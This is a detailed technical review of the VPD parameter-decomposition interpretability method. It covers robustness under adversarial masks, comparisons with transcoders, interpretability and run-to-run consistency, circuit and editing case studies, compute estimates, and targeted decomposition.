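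Applying the adversary's masks to new texts would be a more direct test. The masks should do much less damage there if they rely on noise in one batch, but similar damage if they rely on a fault in the decomposition. The published figures can't distinguish these cases because they measure the damage on the same batch that the adversary used to find the masks.

Despite the interference argument, Bushnaq and colleagues say that their decomposition is less robust than they would like and that they expect substantially better results to be possible. They are also unsure whether it is robust enough for researchers to combine explanations of separate inputs into an account of the whole model. One proposal is to direct the adversary towards more realistic combinations of subcomponents, such as those that matter on other texts in the batch.

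VPD does better by the practical standard mentioned earlier, which covers only the removals people are likely to make. The loss stays at 3.02 or below when everything is kept, when parts are weakened at random and when everything unimportant is removed. But someone might also remove a chosen subset, such as all the subcomponents related to biology, and none of the published figures covers this kind of removal.

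Milder tests can also be badly misleading. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raised this to 0.895 with the rest removed, and to 0.969 with the rest weakened at random. With adversarial masks, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does on the easier tests because other parts of the model raise the probability of different words, and a faithful explanation would have to include those parts. With a larger set of 150 subcomponents, the probability under adversarial masks was 0.443.

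Cao and colleagues are less convinced that training should demand robustness. They tried adding VPD's ablation losses to their own method, found mixed or negative effects, and left them out. The losses may be unnecessary for their aim, which is to find parts that people can interpret and edit. But the result doesn't show whether explanations found without these losses could be combined, which is the main reason Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness.

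### The comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with activation-based methods, Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on the same language model. They replaced all four MLPs at once with each method's reconstruction and measured the rise in loss. They left the attention layers unchanged because transcoders don't cover them. The comparison did not include SAEs.

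The transcoders had about 4,000 or 32,000 latents, with an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active per token. They were trained on 500 million tokens and VPD on about 13 billion, 26 times as many, so the transcoders might have improved with more training.

A latent and a subcomponent are different kinds of object, so a single count of active parts could favour one method. The team therefore measured sparsity in three ways:

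- **Active parts per module.** This is the number of active latents per transcoder or active subcomponents per weight matrix. It favours VPD, which needs two matrices to describe one MLP, and it favours CLTs, whose latents write to several layers.
- **Active parts per MLP output.** This corrects for both advantages. If VPD uses 8 subcomponents in each of an MLP's two matrices, the count is 16. If a CLT has 16 active latents in every layer, the fourth MLP's output draws on all four layers, so the count there is 64.
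- **Active parameters.** A PLT latent has a read vector and a write vector of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 in total. A VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840. A CLT latent in the first layer also has 3,840, because it has one read vector and four write vectors.

VPD had the lower loss at a given level of sparsity on all three measures, so the result doesn't depend on how one counts the parts.

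The result may still depend on how the methods were trained. The transcoders learned to reproduce each MLP's output, while VPD learned to reproduce the model's final predictions, which are what the test measured. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair to the transcoders. An earlier section described a similar effect in SAEs, which raised the loss much less when trained on the model's output.

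### Transcoders trained on the final output

The team then trained new transcoders to match the final predictions, as VPD does. This raises the question of what each transcoder should receive as input when the layers before it have also been replaced. Bushnaq and colleagues used three set-ups, both for training and for testing:

- With clean inputs, every transcoder receives the activations of the original model.
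- With propagated errors, every transcoder receives activations that already contain the mistakes of earlier transcoders.
- With single-layer replacement, only one MLP is replaced at a time.

A perfect copy of each MLP would do equally well in all three, but an imperfect copy may not. Suppose the first MLP outputs 10 but its transcoder outputs only 9. If the second transcoder trains with propagated errors, it can learn to add the missing 1. This improves the final prediction, but the original second MLP doesn't make this correction, and the extra 1 becomes an error when the original first MLP is restored.

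The table gives the rise in loss for PLTs and for VPD using every subcomponent with importance above 0. CLTs showed the same pattern as PLTs.

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested in another set-up |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs, clean inputs | 0.18 with 32 active latents, 0.23 with 16 | 2.9 to 3.5 with propagated errors |
| PLTs, propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| PLTs, single layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
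| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears when the transcoders are tested as they were trained, with clean inputs. PLTs with 16 active latents then raise the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. When errors propagate, the best PLTs match the lower end of VPD's range.

But the PLTs do far worse when the set-up changes. A rise of 2.9 in loss means that the correct token typically gets about a twentieth of its original probability. VPD's results hardly change. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to its subcomponents being pieces of the real weights that work with the model's own nonlinear functions. They think VPD has a higher loss in the matched tests because it is faithful to the model, so it can't gain from learning to compensate for one particular pattern of errors.

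The large differences between set-ups are strong evidence that these transcoders don't simply copy the MLPs, but weaker evidence that transcoders must have this problem. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, VPD masks random selections of matrices during training, which creates conditions resembling both clean inputs and propagated errors. Each transcoder was trained in only one set-up. Training transcoders on a mixture of all three set-ups would show how much of VPD's stability comes from varied training rather than from using the original weights. The PLTs trained on single layers fared better than the others in an unfamiliar set-up, which suggests that the training procedure accounts for some of the difference.

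When they announced the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that VPD compared "somewhat favourably" with transcoders. That is a fair description of these results, and it is more cautious than the claim in the paper's heading that VPD has a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

### Two figures that don't fit together

VPD's own results are also puzzling, because replacing less of the model should normally raise the loss less. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raises the loss by 0.23 when VPD replaces all 24 matrices. In the comparison with transcoders, the same rule raises the loss by 0.32 to 0.42, although VPD replaces only the eight MLP matrices or, in the single-layer test, two of them.

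Bushnaq and colleagues report both results without explaining the difference. It may arise because errors in the attention matrices and the MLP matrices partly cancel, so replacing only the MLPs leaves the MLP errors uncancelled. VPD would then be compensating for its own errors, much as the transcoders do. However, VPD trains with random selections of matrices masked, which should discourage such compensation. Cancellation would also have to be remarkably strong for errors in a single MLP to do more damage than errors in the entire model.

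A difference in measurement seems more likely, such as different evaluation text or a different way of applying the masks. The comparison with transcoders depends on which figures are right. If replacing the MLPs raises the loss by no more than 0.23, VPD matches or beats the clean-input PLTs with 16 active latents and clearly beats the best PLTs with propagated errors. If the increase is 0.32 to 0.42, VPD does worse than those clean-input PLTs and no better than the best PLTs with propagated errors.

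## Are the components interpretable, and what can they explain?

A decomposition can reproduce a model's predictions even if nobody can interpret its parts. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also examined what the subcomponents of their 67-million-parameter model respond to, whether larger decompositions split them, and whether they help explain or change the model's behaviour. Many subcomponents had recognisable roles, but repeated runs of VPD found noticeably different sets of them.

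### When is a subcomponent active?

Causal importance measures whether the model needs a subcomponent at a token. A second measure, the subcomponent activation, measures how strongly the input x lines up with the read vector:

activation = ‖U‖ × (V · x)

The formula includes the length of U because doubling U and halving V leaves the subcomponent unchanged, so the scale of V · x alone would be arbitrary.

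A subcomponent can have a large activation without being important. One query subcomponent in the second layer has a large activation on most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It is usually important after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is", but not after "she" or "they". A query affects the model only if an earlier token has a matching key. The two key subcomponents that match this query respond to "it", "there" and "here", so without one of those words the query has almost nothing to match. This mechanism is crude, since a verb late in a text can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

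Other subcomponents in the same layer are easier to describe. One value subcomponent is active on "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another on words about time or place, such as "December" and "South". An output subcomponent is active in titles and introductions, especially those of scientific papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled each of the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents in about eight words, using up to 30 examples and some statistics. Some labels omit the main pattern. For example, two query subcomponents are active mainly on the tokens just after the start of a text, whatever those tokens are, but their labels don't mention position.

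### Intruder detection

Selected examples can make any method look good, so Bushnaq and colleagues also used intruder detection. A language model acting as judge sees four snippets of text on which a subcomponent is active and one on which it isn't, and must pick out the odd one. This is easy if the four centre on "and", "or", "but" and "&" and the fifth on "December". If the subcomponent responds to a jumble of unrelated things, the judge can only guess, and will be right 20 per cent of the time. To prevent the judge from exploiting differences in how often parts are active, the team chose intruders with a similar frequency of activity.

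VPD's result depends heavily on which causal importances count as activity. Ignoring values below 0.1 greatly improved VPD's scores, bringing them about level with those of transcoders trained layer by layer and above those of transcoders trained on the model's final output.

Weak importances can strongly affect what the judge sees. Suppose a subcomponent has an importance above 0.1 at 100 tokens, all of them conjunctions, and a tiny importance at 300 miscellaneous tokens. A random sample of four active tokens will contain only conjunctions about once in 256 tries, so the judge will nearly always see a mixture, even though the subcomponent's main role is clear.

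Goodfire's version of the paper defends the cut-off because dropping these weak subcomponents raised the loss by only 0.01 in the reconstruction results. The definition of importance also supports the cut-off. Under VPD, an importance of 0.05 means that the model should still work with the subcomponent at 5 per cent of its strength, which is close to not needing it at all.

Tests on networks with known mechanisms are also encouraging. Mayner's grouping experiments at Goodfire, described earlier, recovered the true groups with a score of 0.98 when subcomponents counted as active above 0.1, and 0.76 when the cut-off was 0.01. The best cut-off for a language model could differ.

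Some cut-off for VPD seems fair, even though the transcoders did not get one of their own, because their weakest activity had already been discarded. They used BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in a batch and sets the rest to zero.

The same cut-off should then apply to every other claim about the decomposition. The figure of 205 active subcomponents per token counts every importance above 0, so it describes a different set from the one that scored well with the judge. A cut-off of 0.1 would lower the count and worsen the loss only slightly, which wouldn't hurt VPD's case. Its effect on robustness is less certain, because VPD's training used random and adversarial masks that kept the small importances, and the published results for those masks don't show what happens when all importances below 0.1 become 0.

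Together with the earlier reconstruction results, this gives VPD some advantage over each kind of transcoder on this model. It has a lower loss than layer-trained transcoders at the same sparsity, and its parts are more coherent than those of transcoders trained on the final output.

However, intruder detection only tests whether a part is active on similar inputs, not whether its output has a related meaning. The result may also be specific to small models, since Cao and colleagues found that VPD scored close to chance on larger ones, even with the 0.1 cut-off.

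### Does a larger decomposition split its parts?

If VPD suffered from feature splitting, it should use more subcomponents when given room for more. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it with half, one, two and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents. The number of living subcomponents, meaning those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as capacity grew eightfold. By contrast, transcoders with dictionaries of 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them.

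This count is puzzlingly low compared with the earlier count of 9,972 living subcomponents, which all had an average importance above one in a million. A subcomponent must be active at least once per million tokens to reach that average, so the new definition should give a higher number. Perhaps the new count covers only the MLP matrices, which transcoders can replace, or leaves out weak importances. Neither explanation would undermine the comparison between sizes.

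The flat count seems unlikely to reflect a failure to train the extra subcomponents, because reconstruction and sparsity hardly changed across the four runs. Such a failure was a concern because the team advises that VPD works best with no more than about twice as many subcomponents as it needs, and the largest run had far more. Bushnaq and colleagues also report flat counts in every other model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a two-layer model of children's stories.

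Another check for splitting matched latents or subcomponents from different runs if the cosine similarity of their output vectors was above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57 per cent of the latents had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that they had split. Only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

The 2.7 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because subcomponents from different VPD runs are not very similar. Even between runs of equal size, the best match for a write vector has an average similarity of only 0.48, so many subcomponents may have no match at all, let alone two. The team did find a similar pattern with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7, and far more subcomponents should have a match at 0.3, but the flat count is still the more convincing result.

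### Why removal in any combination discourages splitting

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little splitting. Suppose a weight matrix leaves vectors in a two-dimensional plane unchanged, and its inputs point in four directions, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Two subcomponents are enough, one that reads and writes (1, 0) and another that reads and writes (0, 1). Inputs at 0 and 90 degrees each need one subcomponent and the other inputs need both, so the average is 1.5 per input.

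Suppose we split the mechanism into four subcomponents, each of which reads and writes one of the four directions. On the input (1, 0), the first subcomponent alone correctly returns (1, 0). Every input needs only one subcomponent, so the split looks like an improvement from 1.5 to 1.

This decomposition fails when the supposedly unneeded specialists are on. The 45-degree specialist also responds to (1, 0), because the two directions overlap, and adds (0.5, 0.5) to the output. The output becomes (1.5, 0.5), which is too long and points the wrong way. If the 135-degree specialist is on as well, it adds (0.5, −0.5), and the output becomes (2, 0), twice what it should be. VPD's masks create such cases all the time, so training would not produce this decomposition.

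VPD could make the four components add up to the right matrix by halving each specialist, but each input would then need three of them instead of one. The original pair needs only 1.5 on average, so it is again the sparser option.

A transcoder doesn't have to pass this test. Its training never switches on latents that its encoder has left at zero, so it doesn't matter what they would have added. A transcoder could even have a separate latent for every training example. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such a dictionary would memorise the data without revealing anything general about the model.

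The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on how well training enforces it, and the published decomposition isn't fully robust, so some interference of this kind could remain. The test also does little to prevent the opposite fault, in which one subcomponent has several functions. VPD relies on its frequency penalty to prevent that, which doesn't always work. For example, one subcomponent in the first layer is active on female names and words about women, but also in various other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

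### Do different runs find the same parts?

If VPD finds a network's real mechanisms, two runs with different random seeds should find nearly the same parts. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues trained five decompositions of each kind. They matched each part in one run with the most similar part in another, then averaged the cosine similarities. A score of 1 would mean every part has an exact counterpart.

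| Decomposition | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
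| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |

VPD does far worse here than ordinary per-layer transcoders. But its score of 0.28 for whole subcomponents isn't directly comparable with the transcoders' 0.81, because it is a stricter measure. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read vectors multiplied by that of their write vectors, and VPD's scores of 0.52 and 0.48 for these vectors multiply to only 0.25. Those two scores are fairer to compare with 0.81. All the VPD scores are well above those of untrained decompositions, which are about 0.13 for the vectors and 0.01 for whole subcomponents.

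The training goal seems to affect consistency across runs at least as much as whether a method works on weights or activations. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, give slightly less consistent results across runs than VPD does. Matching the final output probably constrains a method less than matching every layer's activations, so different runs can produce different results.

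Some disagreement between runs could also be harmless. In the example with the plane, if the inputs point evenly in all directions, a pair of subcomponents along the diagonals would work exactly as well as the pair along the axes. If one run found the diagonal pair and another found the axis pair, the best similarity would be 0.71 for vectors and 0.5 for whole subcomponents, although both pairs add up to the same matrix. Grouping each pair into a component would make the runs agree perfectly. In practice, grouping raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32, so either this kind of rotation isn't the main cause of the disagreement, or the clustering often groups the wrong subcomponents.

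Bushnaq and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct decomposition. Neural networks are easy to train partly because many settings of the weights work well, and there may likewise be many decompositions that are equally simple and faithful. All else being equal, they would like runs to agree, but they consider faithfulness more important.

That reply is coherent, but it weakens the claim that subcomponents are candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. If a subcomponent were found to detect conjunctions, that finding would belong to one valid account of the network among many. The reply also assumes that each run is faithful, but the low agreement could equally mean that training hasn't converged on a good answer. The disagreement would matter much less if different runs turned out to lead to the same practical conclusions, for instance about which text a given edit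 will affect.

### One attention behaviour across several heads

VPD's subcomponents also cover the query and key matrices, which SAEs and transcoders leave unexplained. VPD treats all the heads in a layer together, so a single subcomponent can act in several heads. For example, a query subcomponent's write vector has 768 entries, 128 for each of the layer's six heads.

A head's attention score for a pair of tokens is then a sum with one term for every pair of query and key subcomponents:

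score = Σ (V_q · x) × (U_q · R U_k) × (V_k · y)

Here x is the activation at the later token and y the activation at the earlier one. U_q and U_k are the parts of the write vectors that belong to this head. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens, so the same two subcomponents can increase attention at one distance and decrease it at another. The second layer has 15 living query and 48 living key subcomponents, so each head has 720 pairs.

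Bushnaq and colleagues used this sum to study previous-token behaviour, a common pattern in which a head attends mostly to the token just before. One head in the second layer gives the previous token about 60 per cent of its attention on average, and several other heads in that layer also give that token a substantial share. The team suspected that one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, active on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens respectively, were responsible for this behaviour. Each has the largest weights of any subcomponent in its matrix. Those weights are largest in the main previous-token head but also considerable in other heads. In several heads, the formula gives this pair a high score at short distances and a weak or negative one at longer distances.

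The team tested the hypothesis by removing query subcomponents one at a time on a set of prompts and measuring the average change in attention. The results supported it, since only removing the suspected subcomponent caused a large drop in attention to recent tokens. Removing most of the others changed very little.

This comparison somewhat favours the suspected subcomponent, because a subcomponent that is active on a few per cent of tokens can't change the average much. Removing such a large query subcomponent could also disturb attention in general. A narrower test avoids both problems. On individual prompts, the team subtracted only this pair's term from the attention scores and left the rest of the query and key in place. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had attended to them strongly or moderately. Together with the effect of distance, this is good evidence that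 one pair of subcomponents produces the behaviour across heads.

It also shows that a subcomponent's role can depend on its partner. The same query subcomponent scores highly at longer distances when paired with a different key subcomponent, which is active on 16 per cent of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. That pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, such as a full stop or a new line. A label for the query subcomponent alone would not distinguish these two behaviours.

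Most query and key subcomponents in this layer have some weight in every head. This is weak evidence that the heads share computation, since VPD does nothing to confine a subcomponent to one head. But VPD can produce localised subcomponents when the model's computation is localised. The query subcomponent for linking verbs, for example, has most of its weight in one head, some in a second and almost none in the other four.

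The team was less sure what information the previous-token heads move. They compared the directions each head reads from and writes to, and found about as much overlap as between random matrices. This weakly suggests that the heads carry different information forward, which would explain why the model uses several.

### How the model predicts "her"

Explaining a whole prediction requires following information through all four layers. For this, Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs, which show how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones on a particular prompt. The attribution from one subcomponent to another is

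attribution = importance of the source × activation of the source × gradient

The gradient measures how much the target's activation changes when the source's activation changes slightly. The calculation blocks gradients that pass through any other subcomponent, so it counts only direct influence.

The graph for "The princess lost her crown" contains the 150 subcomponents mentioned earlier. The team found them by retraining the importances for this single prediction against adversarial masks. Two routes have the largest positive influence on "her".

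The first path begins at "princess", where two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to the word. The second is the one active on female names and words about women. A value subcomponent in the last layer's attention reads what they write, and an output subcomponent writes it at the next token, "lost". The query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token, so the model seems to move this information by ordinary previous-token attention rather than a special search for gendered words. Removing the output subcomponent from the original model changed its top prediction from "her" to "his".

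The second route begins at "lost". Subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to verbs, and a pair in the third layer's MLP then raises the probability of pronouns that could follow a verb. This route doesn't depend on gender.

A matching prompt, "The prince lost his crown", provides a check. The team's graph for it has 160 subcomponents and shares 95 of them with the first graph at the same positions in the text. The shared subcomponents include those in the verb route, and the ones that carry femaleness are absent, as expected if the two routes have been described correctly.

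The six subcomponents that were enough for "her" in the milder tests described earlier also worked on "The lady lost her crown". A corresponding six for "his" produced "his" even on the princess prompt. The four that connect "prince" to the prediction are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. The team suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default. The change from "her" to "his" after a single removal also supports this, but two prompts are too few to establish it as a general rule.

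This account covers only a few of the 150 subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain the rest. An attribution graph also shows how much one part influences another but not the function that connects them, so it only partly explains even the routes it includes.

The team's other example, closing an angle bracket, has more evidence from direct removal. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing either of two MLP subcomponents, one in the third layer and one in the last, lowered the probability to 0.243 or less, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing marks such as ")", so the model apparently still detected that something was open but no longer which kind of bracket it was. Removing the circuit's output subcomponents from the third layer's attention similarly lowered ">" to 0.02 and raised ")"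 from 0.079 to 0.279. These specific, understandable changes in the original model are more persuasive than the graph alone.

### Editing the model's emoticons

An explanation in terms of weights should also let us edit a model by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to edit their model so that it would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, predicting "o" instead of ")" after ":". This is difficult because colons and equals signs mostly occur outside emoticons, where the model's behavior should stay the same.

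They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon and rarely elsewhere. They kept the read vector of one subcomponent, so it would still respond to the same inputs. Then they replaced its write vector with the direction that raises the probability of "o", multiplied by an adjustable strength. The edit required no further training.

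For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method that freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank matrix to add to them. They used either 10 or 947 examples, each consisting of an emoticon's first character and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded predicting "o" after that character and penalised changes to the predictions for the other tokens. They then measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the tokens around emoticons and on general text.

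LoRA with 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures. With only 10 examples, LoRA did better than the edit near emoticons, where it had been trained to avoid side effects, but worse on text in general. Goodfire acknowledges a "performance gap" between the edit and fine-tuning in its summary.

Even this result probably overstates how well the edit works. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. They also measured success only at tokens where the edited subcomponent is active, so any emoticon that subcomponent misses doesn't count against the edit. But this was the first editing technique they tried, and a write vector chosen to avoid disturbing the layer between the edited matrix and the output might have fewer side effects.

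LoRA also relied on VPD, because the team used the subcomponent's causal importance to find the training examples. Finding examples this way may be a more practical use of the decomposition than the edit itself. It works when nobody has labelled any examples, and someone who already has 947 labelled ones has little reason to edit by hand.

A later LessWrong post, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, combines the two approaches by training a single number, the strength of one subcomponent related to German, to remove a model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. With few German tokens to train on, this gave a better trade-off than LoRA. About four tokens were enough to make the model's German predictions no better than uniform guessing. The post concedes that the comparison is "cheating" in a sense, because the decomposition had already used German text,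 as had the people who worked out what the subcomponent does. Similarly, the emoticon edit needed no further training, but finding its subcomponent had already taken 400,000 training steps.

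## How much compute does it take?

Decomposing this small model over those 400,000 training steps probably took more than four times as much compute as training it. Bushnaq and colleagues list VPD's training settings in detail but don't report total compute or GPU hours, so the totals below are estimates based on those settings.

### An estimate from the published settings

Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each token it processes. The forward pass takes about two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the gradients takes about four.

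VPD processed about 13 billion tokens over the whole run, and the original model had trained on about 52 billion.

The network that predicts causal importance is much larger than the model it analyses. Its eight layers have about 403 million parameters, the matrix that reads the model's activations has 57 million, and the matrix that outputs the importances has 80 million. The total of about 540 million is 19 times the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed. Training this network took

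540 million × 6 × 13.1 billion ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The same calculation for the original model, with 67 million parameters and 52.4 billion tokens, gives 2.1 × 10¹⁹. Training the importance network alone therefore took about twice as much compute as training the original model, although it used only a quarter as much text.

VPD also runs the masked model four times per step: once with random masks, twice to search for adversarial masks, and once with the masks from that search. The subcomponents contain about 121 million parameters, more than four times as many as the weights they replace, so each masked run takes more compute than a run of the original model.

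*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) gives rules for counting all this work, including attention and the final step from vectors to token probabilities. The following estimate applies those rules to VPD's settings.

| Work | Operations per token | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, forward pass only | 0.14 billion | 0.02 × 10²⁰ |
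| Importance network | 3.3 billion | 0.44 × 10²⁰ |
| Four masked runs | 3.9 billion | 0.51 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | 7.4 billion | 0.97 × 10²⁰ |

The rules are approximate. They count compute for updating the subcomponents during the adversary's two search runs, although those runs don't update them, and they leave out the remainder Δ. Each error is a little under 10 per cent, and the two roughly cancel.

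An H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of that speed, one H100 would finish the run in about 67 hours. The real run may have taken considerably longer, because VPD also has to move large sets of masks in and out of memory. The adversary keeps a separate source for every subcomponent at each of the 32,768 positions in the batch, about 1.3 billion in total. With the two extra numbers that its optimiser stores for each source, they take up about 15 gigabytes, far less than the terabytes that APD would have needed for this model.

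### Transcoders and tuning

VPD took much more compute than the transcoders in the earlier comparison. Four per-layer transcoders with 32,000 latents each have about 200 million parameters in total, and training them on 500 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. VPD's importance network alone took about 70 times as many operations, and the full VPD run took about 160 times as many. Training per-layer transcoders at all eight combinations of size and sparsity in that comparison would take about 3 per cent of the compute of one VPD run.

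Most of the gap comes from the amount of training text. VPD uses only about six times as much compute per token, but it was trained on 26 times as many tokens, and it isn't clear that it needs that many. VPD also decomposed the attention matrices, which the transcoders did not cover. Even so, activation-based methods currently need far less compute. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a recent example, describes training an SAE with more than a million features on a single GPU by using less precise arithmetic.

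The estimate for VPD also covers only one successful run. Testing every combination of three values for each of the three settings that need the most tuning would take 27 runs. At full length, these would use about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 120 times the compute used to train the original model.

A sensible search would use fewer and shorter runs, but a short run predicts the results of a long one imperfectly. The power p in the importance loss falls throughout training, so the number of active subcomponents starts high and settles only near the end. Bushnaq and colleagues advise watching the importance loss instead, because early in training it predicts the final number better. They also suggest an exploratory run to find how many subcomponents a model needs. Their paper reports at least ten VPD runs on this one model, including repeats with different seeds and sizes. If all ran to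 full length, they took about 10²¹ operations in total.

### What grows with the model

The importance network takes in the activations entering every weight matrix at once, so its input grows with both the width and the depth of the model. For the four-layer model, this input is 27,648 numbers per token. Qwen-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token in the residual stream and 12,288 inside each MLP. An importance network for this model would take in about 1.3 million numbers per token, 48 times as many.

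The output grows too, because the network must predict an importance for every subcomponent. Cao and colleagues describe an importance network for VPD on all of GPT-2 small, which has 85 million weights to decompose. They kept the width and depth that Bushnaq and colleagues used, but the larger input and output matrices give the network about 1.5 billion parameters, 17 times the number of weights being decomposed.

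Estimates for decomposing all of Qwen-3-8B are extrapolations. If the number of subcomponents per matrix grows in proportion to the model's width, the total is about 2.5 million. If the importance network again keeps its original width and depth, its input and output matrices bring it to about 8 billion parameters. If its width and depth grow in proportion to the model's, it has about 144 billion. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend making the network wider than the model's residual stream and at least half as deep as the model, so the smaller version would be well short of their recommendation.

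With 13 billion tokens of text, the full decomposition would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations with the smaller importance network and 2.3 × 10²² with the larger one, or about 8,000 to 16,000 GPU hours at the speed assumed earlier. The totals differ by only a factor of two because the masked runs take the same amount of compute in both cases, so reducing the importance network's compute can't solve the problem by itself.

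This is about as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on 250 to 470 billion tokens. Developers often train such models on trillions of tokens, so VPD might take less compute than the original training for a large model, even though it took more for the small one.

That depends heavily on 13 billion tokens being enough. A larger model has more mechanisms that are rarely used, and VPD needs many examples of each. If the amount of text had to grow in proportion to the number of weights, the decomposition would take as much compute as training the model on 60 to 120 trillion tokens. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

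Bushnaq and colleagues expect that deeper models may also need more adversarial updates per step, and each update requires another masked run. Going from three updates to ten would nearly double the compute needed to decompose even the four-layer model.

Decomposing a single matrix of a large model still requires these masked runs, and each has to continue through every later layer because VPD measures errors in the model's final predictions. Cao and colleagues ran VPD on one attention matrix about halfway through Qwen-3-8B, using 2 billion tokens and a much smaller importance network. By a similar calculation, this took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, twice as many as decomposing the entire four-layer model. Their own method compares outputs at the matrix itself, which avoids most of this computation.

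### Decomposing only what some inputs need

In their April 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues suggested saving compute by applying VPD to a subset of the data. In July, Vigouroux and Sharkey published a way to do this, called targeted parameter decomposition. Sharkey also co-authored VPD.

Training only on the chosen inputs doesn't work well, because their activations cover only some of the directions that the model uses on other text. The training leaves the subcomponents arbitrary in every other direction, so removing one could have unpredictable effects on that other text.

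Targeted decomposition alternates between the chosen inputs and general text. On the chosen inputs, an adversary weakens the remainder Δ, so a small number of subcomponents must reproduce the model's output without it. On general text, Δ stays fully on and can hold everything that isn't needed for the chosen inputs. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of text but not to Δ. The penalty is therefore lowest when mechanisms that matter only on general text stay in Δ, and the subcomponents learn to interfere with general text as little as possible.

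Vigouroux and Sharkey first targeted three of the 100 functions in the one-layer toy network with 50 neurons. Their method found exactly three mechanisms in the input matrix. It converged in about 500 steps, compared with about 2,500 for a full decomposition. It could also work with as few as five subcomponents per matrix, while the full decomposition needs at least 100.

They then targeted CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, in the same four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. The new decomposition had 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full one, and took about 7 per cent of the compute. According to the settings, the run processed a quarter as many tokens, and each token took a little over a quarter as much compute, mainly because the importance network was a tenth of the size.

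Vigouroux and Sharkey report that this decomposition was at least as accurate as the full one. Its KL divergence under adversarial masks averaged 0.45, with about 90 active subcomponents per token. The full decomposition had a KL divergence of 0.93 in its final adversarial evaluation and used 205 subcomponents per token, but those figures are for general text. CSS is much more repetitive, so some of the improvement may come from easier data.

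The subcomponents seem specific to the task. With only those 1,638 switched on, the model's predictions stayed fairly close to the original's on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and on English the model mostly predicted "the". Some of the subcomponents were also narrow enough that removing them from the full model had little effect on other languages. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

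Targeting also allowed a test on a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights to decompose. The target was two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Counted the same way, this run took less than 1 per cent of the compute of the full VPD run on the smaller model. It found 248 subcomponents. Removing the subcomponents specific to one line erased that line's completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged (KL divergence below 0.01).

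Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the write vectors of two pairs of subcomponents, adjusting their strengths to match. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is better evidence than the removals, because decompositions are never trained on swaps. The edit is also much cleaner than the emoticon one, though they point out that short memorised sequences are easy to edit.

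### What the cheaper version leaves out

The saving comes from explaining less of the model. A target the size of CSS takes 7 per cent of the compute of a full decomposition, so about 14 such targets would take as much compute as decomposing the whole model. A researcher also has to choose the targets in advance. This requires only some relevant text, not a theory of what the model does with it, but mechanisms that the model doesn't use on that text stay hidden in Δ.

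A targeted decomposition can also find different subcomponents from a full one. On the same two Python lines, the full decomposition of the four-layer model uses 1,708 subcomponents, while the targeted one has 77. One reason is that two mechanisms in the same matrix can merge into a single subcomponent if they are always active together, at a constant strength, on the chosen text. But two targeted runs with different seeds agreed closely, and 69 of the 77 subcomponents had a strong match when Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model on each line separately.

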